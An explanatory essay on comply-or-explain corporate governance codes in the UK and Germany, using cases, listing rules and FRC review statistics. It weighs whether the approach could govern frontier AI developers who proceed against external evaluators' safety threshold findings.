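# Comply-or-explain codes as a model for departing from external AI safety findings

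## What is comply or explain, and why consider it for AI safety findings?

Comply or explain is a rule under which a company must either follow a recommended practice or publicly explain why it has not. The best-known example is the UK Corporate Governance Code, a set of standards for the boards of companies listed in London, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) writes and revises. The Code's principles are general standards, and every company covered must apply them and report how it did so. Its provisions are specific practices, such as keeping the jobs of chair and chief executive separate, and a company may depart from any of them as long as it explains why. The duty to report comes from the UK's listing rules. Cheffins and Reddy (2022), in *Thirty Years and Done*, call the British model a precedent for codes in nearly 100 countries.

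The same approach might also be useful in AI safety. Outside organisations now test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, and somebody has to decide what happens when a company does not accept a tester's conclusion about its model. One option is to let the company go ahead anyway, provided it says publicly that it is doing so and why. How well that would work depends a good deal on how comply or explain works for ordinary companies, so we begin with an ordinary case.

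### A chair who stays past nine years

Under Provision 19 of the Code, a chair should not stay in post more than nine years after first joining the board. Such limits address an old worry that directors who stay too long stop challenging the people they are supposed to oversee. Archie Norman became chairman of the retailer Marks & Spencer in September 2017, so he reached the limit in September 2026.

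In October 2025, eleven months before the limit, Marks & Spencer announced in *Marks and Spencer Chairmanship* (2025) that Norman would stay for three more years in principle, subject to a yearly review by independent directors and a yearly shareholder vote. The press reported the decision the same day, and Bloomberg Law's *M&S Extends Chairman's Tenure to Help Move on From Cyberattack* (2025) also mentioned the nine-year rule. Marks & Spencer's *Corporate Governance Statement 2026* (2026) gave fuller reasons. The company was partway through a long overhaul of its business and still recovering from a cyber incident, the board wanted continuity, and major shareholders had backed the idea when consulted. Norman chairs the committee that handles board appointments, but he took no part in its decision on his own future. At the annual meeting on 7 July 2026, 97.57% of the votes cast were for re-electing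 him, according to the results published by Marks & Spencer (2026).

This case shows how comply or explain works. The company had to tell its owners about the extension, and they could have removed him. It did not need a regulator's approval, and it did not have to prove in advance that nine years was the wrong limit for its board.

This case is tidier than most, though, because the company explained itself before it had departed from anything and could still truthfully report full compliance for the year to March 2026. The provision also allows some flexibility. When the FRC introduced the nine-year limit in 2018, there was concern about its effect on sitting chairs, 19 of them in the FTSE 100 alone. Board Agenda (2018) reported that the FRC softened the final text so that a company could extend the period "for a limited time" with a clear explanation. One could therefore argue that Marks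 & Spencer is using an exception rather than departing from the provision, but the FRC doesn't seem troubled by the distinction. Board Agenda (2026) reports that its chief executive, Richard Moriarty, has cited the company, along with British American Tobacco, as an example of the flexibility he wants boards to use.

### The Cadbury Report and its reasoning

The rule comes from a committee that the FRC, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up in May 1991 under Sir Adrian Cadbury. Confidence in company accounts was low, and the scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's business empire kept the subject in the news. The committee's report of December 1992, usually known as the Cadbury Report, set out a short code of best practice (Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance, 1992). It recommended that every listed company state in its annual report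 whether it complied, and "identify and give reasons for any areas of non-compliance". Cheffins and Reddy point out that the phrase "comply or explain" does not appear in the report. Philip Shrives and Niamh Brennan, two professors writing in Board Agenda, credit the phrase to William Kay, a Financial Times journalist who used it shortly afterwards.

The committee argued against making the code law on the grounds that companies differ. It wanted each company to follow the code in the light of its own circumstances and to put substance ahead of form. For example, it thought that the jobs of chair and chief executive should in principle be separate, because combining them concentrates power. A company that combined them needed a strong independent element on its board to provide the same protection. Smaller companies that could not yet meet every item could give their reasons instead. In the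 FRC's *Comply or Explain* (2012), Ira Millstein, an American lawyer who later worked with Cadbury on international governance principles, described the underlying belief that no one prescription is right for all times and places. The FRC still gives much the same justification. Its guide to the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) lists size, complexity, geography and ownership structure among the factors that can make an alternative arrangement better.

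The second argument was about how boards respond to rules. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance expected a statute to set a minimum standard, and boards to meet its letter while ignoring its spirit. A voluntary code with compulsory disclosure would instead rely on pressure from shareholders. The committee accepted that this flexibility would allow some failures. It conceded that no system of control can eliminate fraud without restricting companies so tightly that they cannot compete, and it warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back the code.

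### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and outside evaluators

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since September 2023, a number of them have published safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a certain threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework, and that four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, counted twelve published policies when it compiled the document. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the usual design as a series of risk levels, each requiring particular safeguards. METR notes that California's SB 53 now requires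 large frontier developers to publish a framework.

A developer can run its own tests and decide which rung a model has reached, but outsiders then have to take its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that customers, governments and the public often cannot tell whether a company is following its own framework. This has led to interest in external evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three main functions that their assessments can serve, including confirmation and robustness. In a confirmatory assessment, the evaluator reviews the developer's own tests and checks whether the conclusions follow. In a robustness assessment, the evaluator uses different methods to test the same safety claims. Robustness assessments seem more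 likely to cause disagreement, because a developer that dislikes the result can dispute the method.

The value of an evaluator's conclusion depends on what the evaluator could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers do give access to non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms few outsiders see, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR had better terms for its Frontier Risk Report. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to non-public information and let it publish without their approval.

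A threshold finding is an external evaluator's conclusion that a model has reached a level of capability or risk at which safeguards or a pause are due. Suppose, as could plausibly happen, that a developer's framework rules out releasing any model that can guide a beginner through a serious cyberattack unless certain protections are in place. The developer tests its new model and concludes that it falls just below this threshold. The evaluator uses harder tasks or more patient prompting and concludes that the model is above it. What should the developer have to do?

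### The proposal and its two alternatives

Under the proposed comply-or-explain rule, when an external evaluator finds that a model has crossed a threshold calling for a pause or stronger safeguards, the developer may comply by pausing or putting the safeguards in place. It may also proceed without doing so, and the evaluator cannot veto that decision, but the developer must publish the fact that it is acting against the finding, along with its reasons.

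"Proceed" can mean training a model further or using it inside the company, as well as releasing it to the public. Brundage and colleagues observe that harm can arise even when a model never reaches an outside customer, so a rule that covered only releases would be too narrow.

Comply or explain falls between a binding ruling, under which a finding that stands would stop the model whatever the developer thinks, and advice that the developer can ignore in silence. Major developers have taken different positions within this range. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares plans from OpenAI and Anthropic that appeared eight days apart. OpenAI's plan includes an evaluator that cannot block deployment, while Anthropic's is modelled on the US aviation regulator and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model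 that fails its tests. A plan without the power to block deployment leaves open whether the developer must respond to findings. Comply or explain would require the developer to follow a finding or give reasons for departing from it.

Each alternative handles mistakes differently. An evaluator can be wrong, particularly if it has limited access. Under a binding ruling, that error halts a safe model. Under silent advice, the same error does almost no harm, but the developer can ignore a correct warning without anyone outside the company hearing of it. Comply or explain is meant to avoid both outcomes by leaving the decision with the developer and exposing its reasoning. The main concern is that the developer, which usually knows the model best, also has the most to gain from going ahead.

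The Cadbury reasoning only partly applies to threshold findings. A code provision is a general recommendation that will fit some companies badly, so a company can depart from it without implying that the drafters made a mistake. A threshold finding concerns one model, whose particular circumstances the evaluator has already examined. A developer could still argue that the threshold was badly drawn or that another protection does the same job, but often it would be claiming that the evaluator got the facts wrong. A board that departs from a nine-year limit, by contrast, doesn't need to dispute whether nine years have passed. Duties to respond to a specific outside recommendation may therefore be closer precedents than governance codes.

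The consequences of failure also differ. The Cadbury committee could accept occasional fraud because the alternative was to hamper every company in the country. It is much less clear that anyone should accept the same tradeoff for an AI model that might help cause a catastrophe.

### What the rule needs in order to work

A comply-or-explain rule helps only if the company truthfully states that it has departed, its explanation is informative, and an audience is able to respond. The evidence from company codes and from what AI developers have done so far has to be judged against these three requirements.

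The first matters because a departure that never comes to light is never explained. In its reviews of annual reports, the FRC found several companies that claimed full compliance when they had plainly departed from a provision (*Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting*, 2026). Part of the cause may be that investors and their advisers tend to view any departure with suspicion, which FRC (2026) blames for companies declaring full compliance even where another arrangement would suit them better. An AI developer could fail in the same way by proceeding while describing the finding as inconclusive, or by concealing the finding. Whether outsiders could catch this depends largely on who controls publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the evaluator keep editorial control, with the developer entitled to correct factual errors within a set time and to redact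 only narrowly defined material.

An explanation has to give reasons for a departure as well as disclose it. According to Shrives and Brennan, German codes of this type have required companies to disclose a departure but not to give a reason for it. Under the FRC's checklist for companies, a good explanation sets out the background, gives a convincing rationale, deals with the risks and what the company is doing about them, states when (if ever) the company intends to comply, and is understandable and persuasive. Marks & Spencer does fairly well on this test. The paragraph on Provision 19 in its governance statement identifies the provision, gives company-specific reasons and sets a term of three years. It doesn't cover the risks of a long-serving chair, though it refers readers to the annual report for more. The FRC reproduces another company's explanation as an example of vagueness, in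 which the directors have determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". This is boilerplate, standard wording that could appear in any company's report. An AI developer could easily write something similar, such as that it has carefully considered the evaluator's concerns and remains confident in its safeguards.

Somebody then has to read the explanation and be able to act on it. The Cadbury committee looked mainly to shareholders and financial institutions, with some help from the press, and the FRC still leaves investors to decide whether an explanation is good enough. Shrives and Brennan doubt that investors do this, citing research that finds shareholders apathetic even when explanations are insufficient. Cheffins and Reddy object that a mechanism that relies on shareholders for enforcement is poorly suited to protecting anybody else, which may be the more serious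 problem for AI. Shareholders bear much of the loss if a retailer keeps the wrong chairman, but much of the harm from a developer's mistake about a dangerous model falls on people who own no part of the company and have no vote at its meetings.

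## How does the rule work in law, and who checks the statement?

Shareholders are the main enforcers of a comply-or-explain code, but they depend on the law to make companies publish a statement. In the UK, the FRC writes the Code, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the country's financial markets, makes the listing rules that require companies to report against it. Each board publishes its statement in the annual report, and shareholders then judge it. A company that publishes no statement breaks a binding rule, but one that discloses a departure and gives a weak reason for it probably doesn't.

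### The listing rule

The current rule is UKLR 6.6.6R in the FCA's *UKLR 6 Equity shares (commercial companies)*, where the R marks a binding rule. Two of its eleven paragraphs concern the Code. Paragraph (5) requires the annual financial report to include a statement that would "enable shareholders to evaluate how the principles have been applied". Paragraph (6) requires the company to state whether it has "complied throughout the accounting period with all relevant provisions". If it hasn't, it must name the provisions it did not follow, give the period of any departure from a continuing requirement, and set out "the company's reasons for non-compliance".

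Only paragraph (6) gives the company a choice. A board cannot report that it considered a principle and preferred something else. In practice this is less strict than it sounds, because the principles are so broad that, in the FRC's view, every company should be able to apply them. Under Principle K, for example, boards should consider how long their members have served and refresh the membership regularly. Provision 19 makes part of this specific by limiting the chair to nine years. A board that keeps its chair for twelve years departs from the provision, but it can still argue that it has applied the principle if it has considered length of service and brought in new directors elsewhere.

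An AI rule would need a similar division. If a developer could offer an explanation instead of disclosing a threshold finding, outsiders might never learn that the finding existed.

The words "throughout the accounting period" make paragraph (6) stricter than a year-end check. If an independent director resigns without warning and independent directors make up less than half of the board for two months, the company must report this departure from the code even if it has found a replacement by the end of the year.

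The rule is slow, however. Listed companies have four months after the end of their financial year to publish the annual report, so a departure that begins on the first day of the year can go unexplained for sixteen months. That delay matters little for a chair's tenure, but it would be far too long for an AI model already in use. Listing law can require faster disclosure. The same chapter gives a company until the end of the next business day to announce a change of chair.

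The FCA's *DTR 7.2 Corporate governance statements* partly duplicates this rule by requiring the directors' report to include a corporate governance statement that refers to whichever code the company is subject to. Neither rule covers ordinary private companies. The FRC notes that large private companies must disclose their governance arrangements under regulations made in 2018, but need not use the Code to do so.

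### Missing, false and feeble statements

A missing statement is the easiest failure to deal with, because anyone can see that it is missing and that the company has broken UKLR 6.6.6R. Under section 91 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can fine a company for breaking the listing rules or censure it publicly. It can also fine a director who was knowingly involved.

A false statement falls under a different rule, UKLR 1.3.3R, which requires companies to take reasonable care that their regulatory disclosures are accurate and complete. Mondaq's *The FCA Is Reading Your PLC's Announcements*, a law firm's briefing on FCA guidance from August 2026, adds that the FCA expects companies to have adequate systems for preparing these disclosures, and that the most serious cases may amount to market manipulation. The guidance covers stock exchange announcements rather than Code statements,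 but the duty of care is general. Because the rule requires only reasonable care, a company that checked properly and still got something wrong may not have broken it.

The FCA used these powers in 2022, when it publicly censured Carillion, a construction company that had collapsed four years earlier, partly for breaching the older version of the accuracy rule. Carillion had published misleading announcements about its finances, and investors who believed them could lose a great deal of money. A false claim to have followed every provision of the Code is a less obvious target for enforcement. The FRC has found several such claims in its reviews, but its 2026 paper does not name the companies.

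Investors can also sue. Section 90A of the same Act makes a listed company liable for an untrue or misleading statement in its annual report, but only if a senior person at the company knew it was untrue or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was. The investor must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. An investor would struggle to prove that they bought shares because a company said its chair was independent.

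The remaining case is an explanation that is true but poor. Paragraph (6) requires the company to give its reasons but sets no standard for them. The FRC offers its criteria for a good explanation as a checklist and leaves companies to decide how far each one applies. It states in its guidance that the Code "is not a rulebook". If an explanation is weak, investors are supposed to raise it with the company and hold its directors to account.

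The principles arguably impose a stronger duty, but it would probably be hard to enforce. Principle C, new in the 2024 Code, calls for a clear explanation of any departure, and companies cannot depart from a principle, so a board that publishes boilerplate has arguably failed to apply it. But the listing rule requires only a statement of how the company applied the principles, and a regulator would have to show that this statement was missing or misleading. The FCA seems unlikely to bring such a case over a few vague sentences about a chairman's experience.

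The FCA does read some of these statements. Its review in *Corporate Governance* sampled annual reports for 2016 to 2018, considered compliance with the Code then in force, and gave companies observations and suggestions. This is mild supervision, well short of deciding whether a particular board had good reasons for departing from the Code.

### The FRC's role and the abandoned bill

The FRC wrote the Code and reviews a random sample of 100 listed companies' reports each year, but it cannot fine a company for breaching the Code or order it to write a better explanation. Its disciplinary powers are mainly over auditors and accountants, so it may be able to discipline a finance director who is a chartered accountant, but usually not the company's chair.

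Successive governments planned to change this. Two official reviews, by Sir John Kingman in 2018 and Sir Donald Brydon in 2019, recommended reforms after a run of corporate failures. The Audit Reform and Corporate Governance Bill would have replaced the FRC with a statutory regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, and given it power to sanction directors for serious failures in their financial reporting and audit duties. The government has since abandoned the bill but, according to Burrows (2026) in *Corporate Law Update*, still intends to put the FRC on a statutory footing at some point.

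Even the bill would not have created a body to rule on companies' explanations. Its new powers over directors concerned accounts and audit, and most provisions of the Code are about neither. Its abandonment mattered more for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, its operations running and its conduct lawful. Burrows says the government had proposed that boards make a formal statement about these controls, and that a new provision of the Code has effectively replaced that proposal. CPIA's *Provision 29 and non legislative progress towards audit and corporate governance reform* (2026) likewise says that, as legislation became less likely, the Code became the way to bring in at least one of the main reforms. A listed company can therefore decline to make such a statement if it explains why.

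### What the auditors review

Auditors check part of the comply-or-explain statement before the company publishes it. The FCA's rules require a company to have them review the parts that relate to Provision 6, on how staff can raise concerns, and Provisions 24 to 29, on the audit committee, risk and internal control. Most of the controversial explanations concern other provisions. For example, auditors don't have to review a board's reasons for keeping its chair beyond nine years, which fall under Provision 19.

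A review also involves much less checking than an audit. The FRC classes a company's reporting on risk and internal controls as "other information", so the auditor reads it and considers whether it conflicts with the accounts or with anything learned during the audit. An auditor who had found a broken payment control would notice if the board declared that control effective, but would have little to compare with the board's claim about the company's defences against hackers if the auditor had never tested them.

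Sources disagree on whether this has changed. *New corporate governance code controls requirements*, by the consultancy Ankura, reports that the FRC revised three auditing standards in June 2026 to address auditors' responsibilities for the new declaration on controls. The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) says the FRC has not changed or extended the requirements of the relevant standards in response to the Code, and that the auditor's opinion does not cover the declaration. The FRC's account is probably the safer one to follow, since the FRC should know what its own standards require.

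### Provision 29

Provision 29 is the part of the Code that comes closest to a safety claim. For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, it asks the board to declare whether the company's material controls are effective. The earlier Code already asked boards to monitor these controls and review them every year. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* lists what the annual report should now contain:

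- a description of how the board monitored and reviewed the company's risk management and internal controls
- a declaration of the effectiveness of the material controls at the balance sheet date, which is the last day of the financial year
- a description of any material controls that were not working effectively on that date, and of what the board has done or proposes to do about them

A company can therefore comply with Provision 29 while admitting that some of its controls have failed. It departs from the provision only if it leaves out part of this reporting, for example by making no declaration. This is useful because a board can publish bad news and still claim compliance. By contrast, a developer that admits its model has crossed the threshold, and then releases it without the required safeguards, has still departed from the threshold finding.

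The board has considerable say over what it declares. It decides which controls are material, because the FRC considers that this varies with a company's size, business and strategy. It can rely on evidence the company collected itself, and it decides whether to pay for outside assurance. This is much like an AI developer choosing its own safety tests, running them and announcing that it passed, which is the situation external evaluators are meant to improve on.

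Burrows notes that many people see Provision 29 as the UK's answer to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The Act mainly covers controls over financial reporting, whereas Provision 29 also covers controls over operations and legal compliance. But unlike Provision 29, the Act requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on the controls at larger American companies, and an executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison.

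The declaration also applies to a single date. Marks & Spencer's financial year ended on 29 March 2025, and the company disclosed its cyberattack on 22 April. If Provision 29 had been in force, the board would have had to decide whether its cyber controls had been effective on 29 March. It would have known about the attack before publishing its annual report, but a company attacked a few months later in the year would not have.

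Companies have raised this problem with the FRC, which replied that a declaration does not guarantee that there will be no later incident. The FRC has also told them not to disclose the specific technical controls they use against cyberattacks, according to Mondaq. This is sensible, since a detailed description could help an attacker, and AI developers could fairly say the same about some of their safeguards. But it leaves readers with a conclusion they cannot test. Independent review of the evidence therefore matters a great deal, and Provision 29 lets the board decide whether to have one.

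It is too early to say how boards will handle this, because companies whose financial year matches the calendar year will make their first declarations in early 2027, and Marks & Spencer will follow a few months later.

### Germany's statutory declaration

Germany puts the duty in company law. Under section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act, the management board of a listed company and the supervisory board that oversees it must declare every year whether the company has followed, and is now following, the recommendations of the German Corporate Governance Code. They must name any recommendations the company has not followed or is not following, and explain why. The company must keep the declaration permanently available on its website.

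When the section took effect in 2002, a company only had to identify the recommendations it did not follow, which is the practice Shrives and Brennan describe. In 2009, Parliament added the duty to give reasons, to bring German law into line with a European directive.

German courts also read the declaration as a statement of what the boards currently intend to do, so boards that change their minds during the year must correct it at once. A British company in the same position can generally wait for its next annual report. The German approach seems much more suitable for a developer that has publicly accepted an evaluator's finding and later decides to go ahead anyway.

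The larger difference is what happens when the declaration is false. The leading case involved Deutsche Bank, which was in a long legal fight with the media owner Leo Kirch. The German code recommended that a supervisory board tell shareholders about conflicts of interest among its members. Deutsche Bank had declared that it followed this recommendation, but the supervisory board's report did not mention the conflict created by the Kirch dispute. In February 2009 the Federal Court of Justice held that the false declaration was a ground for annulling the shareholders' votes to discharge the boards, which are yearly votes approving how the directors have run or supervised the company. Losing a discharge is embarrassing for directors, but they keep their jobs and lose no money.

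The court has since limited this remedy. Later in 2009 it held that the missing information must matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. In 2018 it decided that a false declaration does not invalidate the election of a supervisory board member. Directors may in theory also owe the company damages, but a claimant would have to show that the declaration itself caused a loss, which is about as hard as in the UK.

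German law lets a single shareholder challenge a false declaration in court without waiting for a regulator to act. This is an advantage over the British system, which depends heavily on the FCA's priorities. It doesn't help against poor explanations, though, because the court decides whether the declaration was accurate and complete, not whether the boards' reasons were good. Only shareholders can sue, so someone harmed by an AI model would need a right to sue that neither country's system provides.

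### The FCA's decision on sustainability reporting

The most recent test of comply or explain came in September 2026, when the FCA had to decide how firmly to require companies to report on climate change and other sustainability risks. Its existing climate rule was comply or explain. In January 2026 it had proposed making most climate reporting mandatory under the new UK Sustainability Reporting Standards. The proposal would have kept comply or explain for wider sustainability matters and for Scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers and are hard to measure.

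The FCA's final policy, *PS26/19* (2026), dropped the mandatory part and put all of the new standards on a comply-or-explain basis. The rules apply to accounting periods starting on or after 1 January 2027, with the first reports due in 2028. Davis Polk's *UK Listed Companies To Report Under New Sustainability Standards From 2027* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the change to feedback about the cost for smaller companies and the risk of making London less attractive for listings. The FCA rejected the option of exempting small companies and keeping the duty for everyone else, because a company's exposure to climate risk depends on its business, not its size.

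According to Mondaq's *The UK Sustainability Reporting Standards*, around a third of respondents wanted the wider sustainability disclosures to be mandatory, arguing that comply or explain could lead companies to leave out financially important information. The FCA replied that a separate rule already requires companies to disclose their principal risks. Two of its own advisory panels had raised the opposite concern, warning that the January proposals would make London's main market "an outlier".

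An explanation under the new rules has to contain more than the Code requires. A company that does not make the full climate disclosures must summarise the requirements it has not met, give its reasons, and describe any steps it is taking or planning to meet them later. It does not have to commit to a date, although the current climate rule requires one. It must also state whether anyone outside the company has checked its disclosures or its explanations and, if so, name the provider and say what the check covered. A company that has not had them checked does not have to say why.

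The FCA has gone further by trying to define a good explanation. Its draft technical note, TN 803.1, published for comment until 28 October 2026, gives guidance on how much detail to include and some sample explanations. Davis Polk reports that at a webinar on 19 October the FCA said explanations should be clear, concise and specific to the company, and that a generic statement that data is unavailable will generally not be enough. The FCA plans to monitor quality with the FRC, partly by reviewing particular themes across many companies. This is closer supervision than the Code has ever had, but the FCA will not set out its approach until the second half of 2027, and nobody yet knows what it will do about a company that ignores the guidance.

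The body that checks these statements may have many to read. Mondaq's *FCA Finalises UK SRS-aligned Sustainability Disclosure Rules For Listed Issuers* reports that the FCA expects more than a third of domestic companies to explain rather than comply with most of the standards. At that level, explaining is no longer an exception, and investors will find it harder to compare companies.

Because the disclosures go in the annual report, companies face the same liability for them as for their financial statements. The FCA's special protection for forward-looking statements in prospectuses does not extend to annual reports. This gives boards a good reason to be accurate, but it may also encourage them to write as little as possible about their plans. Under the guidance, boards should give specific explanations, but their lawyers will be advising caution.

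Davis Polk reports that the new rules exempt a company from explaining anything if climate or other sustainability matters are not financially material to it, and that the company makes the initial judgment. This is a reasonable way to spare businesses with nothing useful to report on sustainability. In an AI rule, the same exemption would let a developer avoid explaining a threshold finding by deciding that the finding was unimportant.

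## How often do companies depart, and how good are their explanations?

In 2022, nearly three-quarters of the companies in the FRC's sample reported departing from at least one provision of the Code. The share fell to just over a quarter by 2024 and rose again in 2026. Each year the FRC reads the annual reports of a new random sample of 100 companies and counts those that disclose a departure. The counts below come from the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) for 2021 to 2024, its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) for 2025, and its *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) for 2026.

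| Year of review | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting a departure | 64 | 73 | 63 | 28 | 25 | 39 |

The FRC thinks a company that explains a sensible alternative shows better governance than one that mechanically complies with every provision, so it doesn't regard a high number of departures as bad. The counts still show how often companies use the freedom the Code gives them, but a single provision badly distorts the figures.

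### Pensions and the fall after 2023

The 2018 Code introduced Provision 38, under which executives' pension contributions should be in line with those of the wider workforce. Many companies had already signed contracts promising their executives more. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021) includes a model explanation for a company whose chief executive had a contractual right to a pension worth 25% of salary, while staff received 10%. The chief executive agreed to give up five percentage points a year, so that the two figures would match by January 2023.

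Companies that ended or renegotiated contracts like this one no longer had a departure to report. The FRC attributed the 2024 fall in reported departures mainly to growing compliance with Provision 38.

That is probably right, but pensions don't seem to explain everything. In 2021, 64 companies reported a departure and 27 declared one from Provision 38, so at least 37 must have departed from something else. In 2025, only 25 companies reported any departure, and three of them gave an explanation under Provision 38, so departures from the rest of the Code must also have become less common, at least in the companies sampled. In 2024, the FRC also found fewer departures from the provisions on the chair's tenure and independence and on board and committee membership.

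The low counts of 2024 and 2025 may be a return to normal. Grant Thornton's *Corporate Governance Review 2020* found that 59% of companies claimed full compliance with the new Code, compared with 73% under the old Code a year earlier. So only about a quarter of companies admitted a departure before Provision 38 existed. The law firm Macfarlanes reports that the FRC describes the 39 departing companies in 2026 as broadly consistent with a long-term pattern of around one third. The FRC may have the level before Provision 38 in mind. Its own counts since 2021 average nearly half, so the description fits only if one excludes the years when pensions inflated them.

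### What a count can show

Two random samples of 100 companies can easily differ by ten or so even if nothing has changed, so the dip from 28 to 25 is not evidence of a change. The rise from 25 to 39 is probably real, because it is slightly more than chance would usually produce.

The cause of the rise is less clear. The 2026 review was the first to cover reports under the 2024 Code, and the FRC has spent several years urging companies to use the Code's flexibility. Its latest guidance on explanations, from March 2026, probably came too late to make much difference, since companies with a December year end must publish their reports by the end of April. The mix of companies may also have changed. The FRC found slightly more departures among small companies, which it examined separately for the first time in 2026.

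The kinds of departure have also changed. In 2021 the most common one concerned pensions, usually because a company had signed a contract before the provision existed. In 2026 the most common ones concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and the yearly review of the board's performance. Boards generally have more choice about these matters, so companies may be using the Code's flexibility more deliberately now than in 2022, even though far fewer report a departure.

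A count of companies also gives every departure the same weight. A board that lost a director in March and found a replacement in May adds one to the total, and so does a board whose founder has been in the chair for twenty years. The FRC's 2024 review gives some idea of the mixture. It sorted 26 companies by when they expected to follow the provision again:

- 11 had already done so by the end of the year
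- 3 gave a date
- 3 said that they would at some point but gave no date
- 9 gave no indication

Nearly half of these departures had ended before anyone read about them, and about a third might never end, but a count treats them all alike. A yearly count of departures from AI threshold findings would have the same weakness, because a developer that put a safeguard in place a week late would count the same as one that released a dangerous model without it.

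### Companies that claim full compliance while departing

The counts cover only the departures companies admit. In 2020 the FRC checked companies' compliance statements against the rest of their annual reports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC annual review of the UK Corporate Governance Code* (2020) reports the FRC's concern that an unexpectedly high number of companies claimed full compliance but could not demonstrate it. Simmons & Simmons' *Box-tickers beware* adds that some companies gave vague explanations year after year instead of declaring a departure. The FRC's February 2021 guidance describes a company that had not acknowledged any departure from the nine-year limit, although its chair had been on the board for more than 20 years.

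The best figures are again on pensions. Of the companies in the 2020 sample that had not aligned their executives' pensions with those of the workforce, only 16% declared a departure from Provision 38. A year later, the FRC put that share at 43%.

Eleven companies declared a pension departure in 2020 and 27 did in 2021. Together with these percentages, those counts imply that about 69 companies in the earlier sample and 63 in the later one had actually departed, so the number that departed without declaring it would have fallen from about 58 to about 36. Declared departures therefore more than doubled in a year when actual departures probably fell slightly. Anyone who relied on the declared figures would have wrongly concluded that companies were getting worse at following the provision, when they were becoming more honest about departing from it.

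Outside surveys can repeat the error. EY's *Almost two thirds of FTSE 350 companies fully compliant* (2020) appeared two months before the FRC's 2020 review and found that 61 of 100 large and medium-sized companies had complied with every provision. In reports from about the same period, the FRC found that most of its sample had not aligned executive pensions with those of the workforce. The FRC's sample included smaller companies, which could explain some of the difference, but EY probably took many companies' claims of compliance at face value.

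Some of the false claims were probably honest mistakes. Provision 41 asks for a description of the remuneration committee's work under seven headings, and the FRC found companies that claimed to comply without covering all seven. Others lacked the formal policy that Provision 36 calls for on how long executives must keep their shares after leaving. These companies said they would look at the matter when they next revised their pay policy, but did not report a departure from the Code in the meantime. A company secretary could overlook either of these much more easily than a chair who has been there for two decades.

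Undisclosed departures seem to have become less common. In 2021 the FRC listed ten provisions, besides the one on pensions, from which companies had departed without disclosing it, and said the list was incomplete. By 2024 it was reporting only "a small number" of such companies, far fewer than the year before. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) says that almost all the companies reporting a departure in the FRC's latest review clearly identified the provision. This is encouraging, but it covers only companies that disclosed a departure, and the FRC's announcement of the review gives no figure for those that didn't.

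The apparent size of the problem also depends on how strictly one reads the Code. In the same 2024 review, the FRC found 25 companies that did not report, or did not report clearly, whether they had carried out the review of internal controls that the Code already called for. One could reasonably count these as undisclosed departures, and there were nearly as many of them as companies that disclosed a departure of any kind.

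The FRC could find false claims because annual reports contain the evidence against them. A company has to publish its directors' pensions and normally gives the date the chair joined the board, so a reader can compare these facts with the compliance statement. Outsiders would need their own list of threshold findings to check a developer's claim that it had followed every one.

### The quality of the explanations

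When companies did disclose a departure in 2020, their explanations were usually inadequate. The FRC identified 74 departures in its sample and considered only four of the explanations high quality. In one case, the company gave no explanation. The most common departure was from Provision 9, which says that a chair should be independent when appointed and should not also be the chief executive. Sixteen companies declared a departure from it, and none gave a satisfactory explanation.

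The FRC made similar complaints in its next few reviews. In 2021 it found no significant improvement and said that most explanations lacked supporting information or used boilerplate. In a later review, quoted in FM magazine's *UK FRC*, it found that some companies gave only a date for returning to compliance, without explaining why they had departed. In 2024 it said that explanations were often vague and that it was sometimes difficult to see how the departure was in the company's interests.

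The FRC's 2024 example of a poor explanation was that a chair was staying beyond nine years because of their valuable experience or knowledge. The FRC points out that any board member is expected to have experience and knowledge, so this doesn't explain why the company needs to keep this one. The explanation is boilerplate because it would fit almost any long-serving chair.

The problem predates the 2018 Code. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2020) reports that the FCA reviewed annual reports for 2016 to 2018 and found that some governance disclosures were boilerplate and changed little from year to year.

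*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and studied both their compliance and their reasons for departing. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed often relied on standard explanations. This is worrying because rising compliance can look like success to anyone who doesn't read the explanations. Shrives and Brennan later developed a typology for grading the quality of explanations, so that researchers could do more than record whether a company had given one.

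Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2013), in *Applying the 'comply-or-explain' principle*, examined 257 listed companies in the UK and Germany and sorted their 715 departures by type of justification. Some companies offered no real justification or only described what they did instead. Some pointed to their own circumstances, such as their size or a change under way on the board. Others objected to the recommendation itself, for example as ineffective. An AI developer might likewise announce that it is proceeding without justifying the decision, argue that its model is a special case, or reject the threshold as badly drawn.

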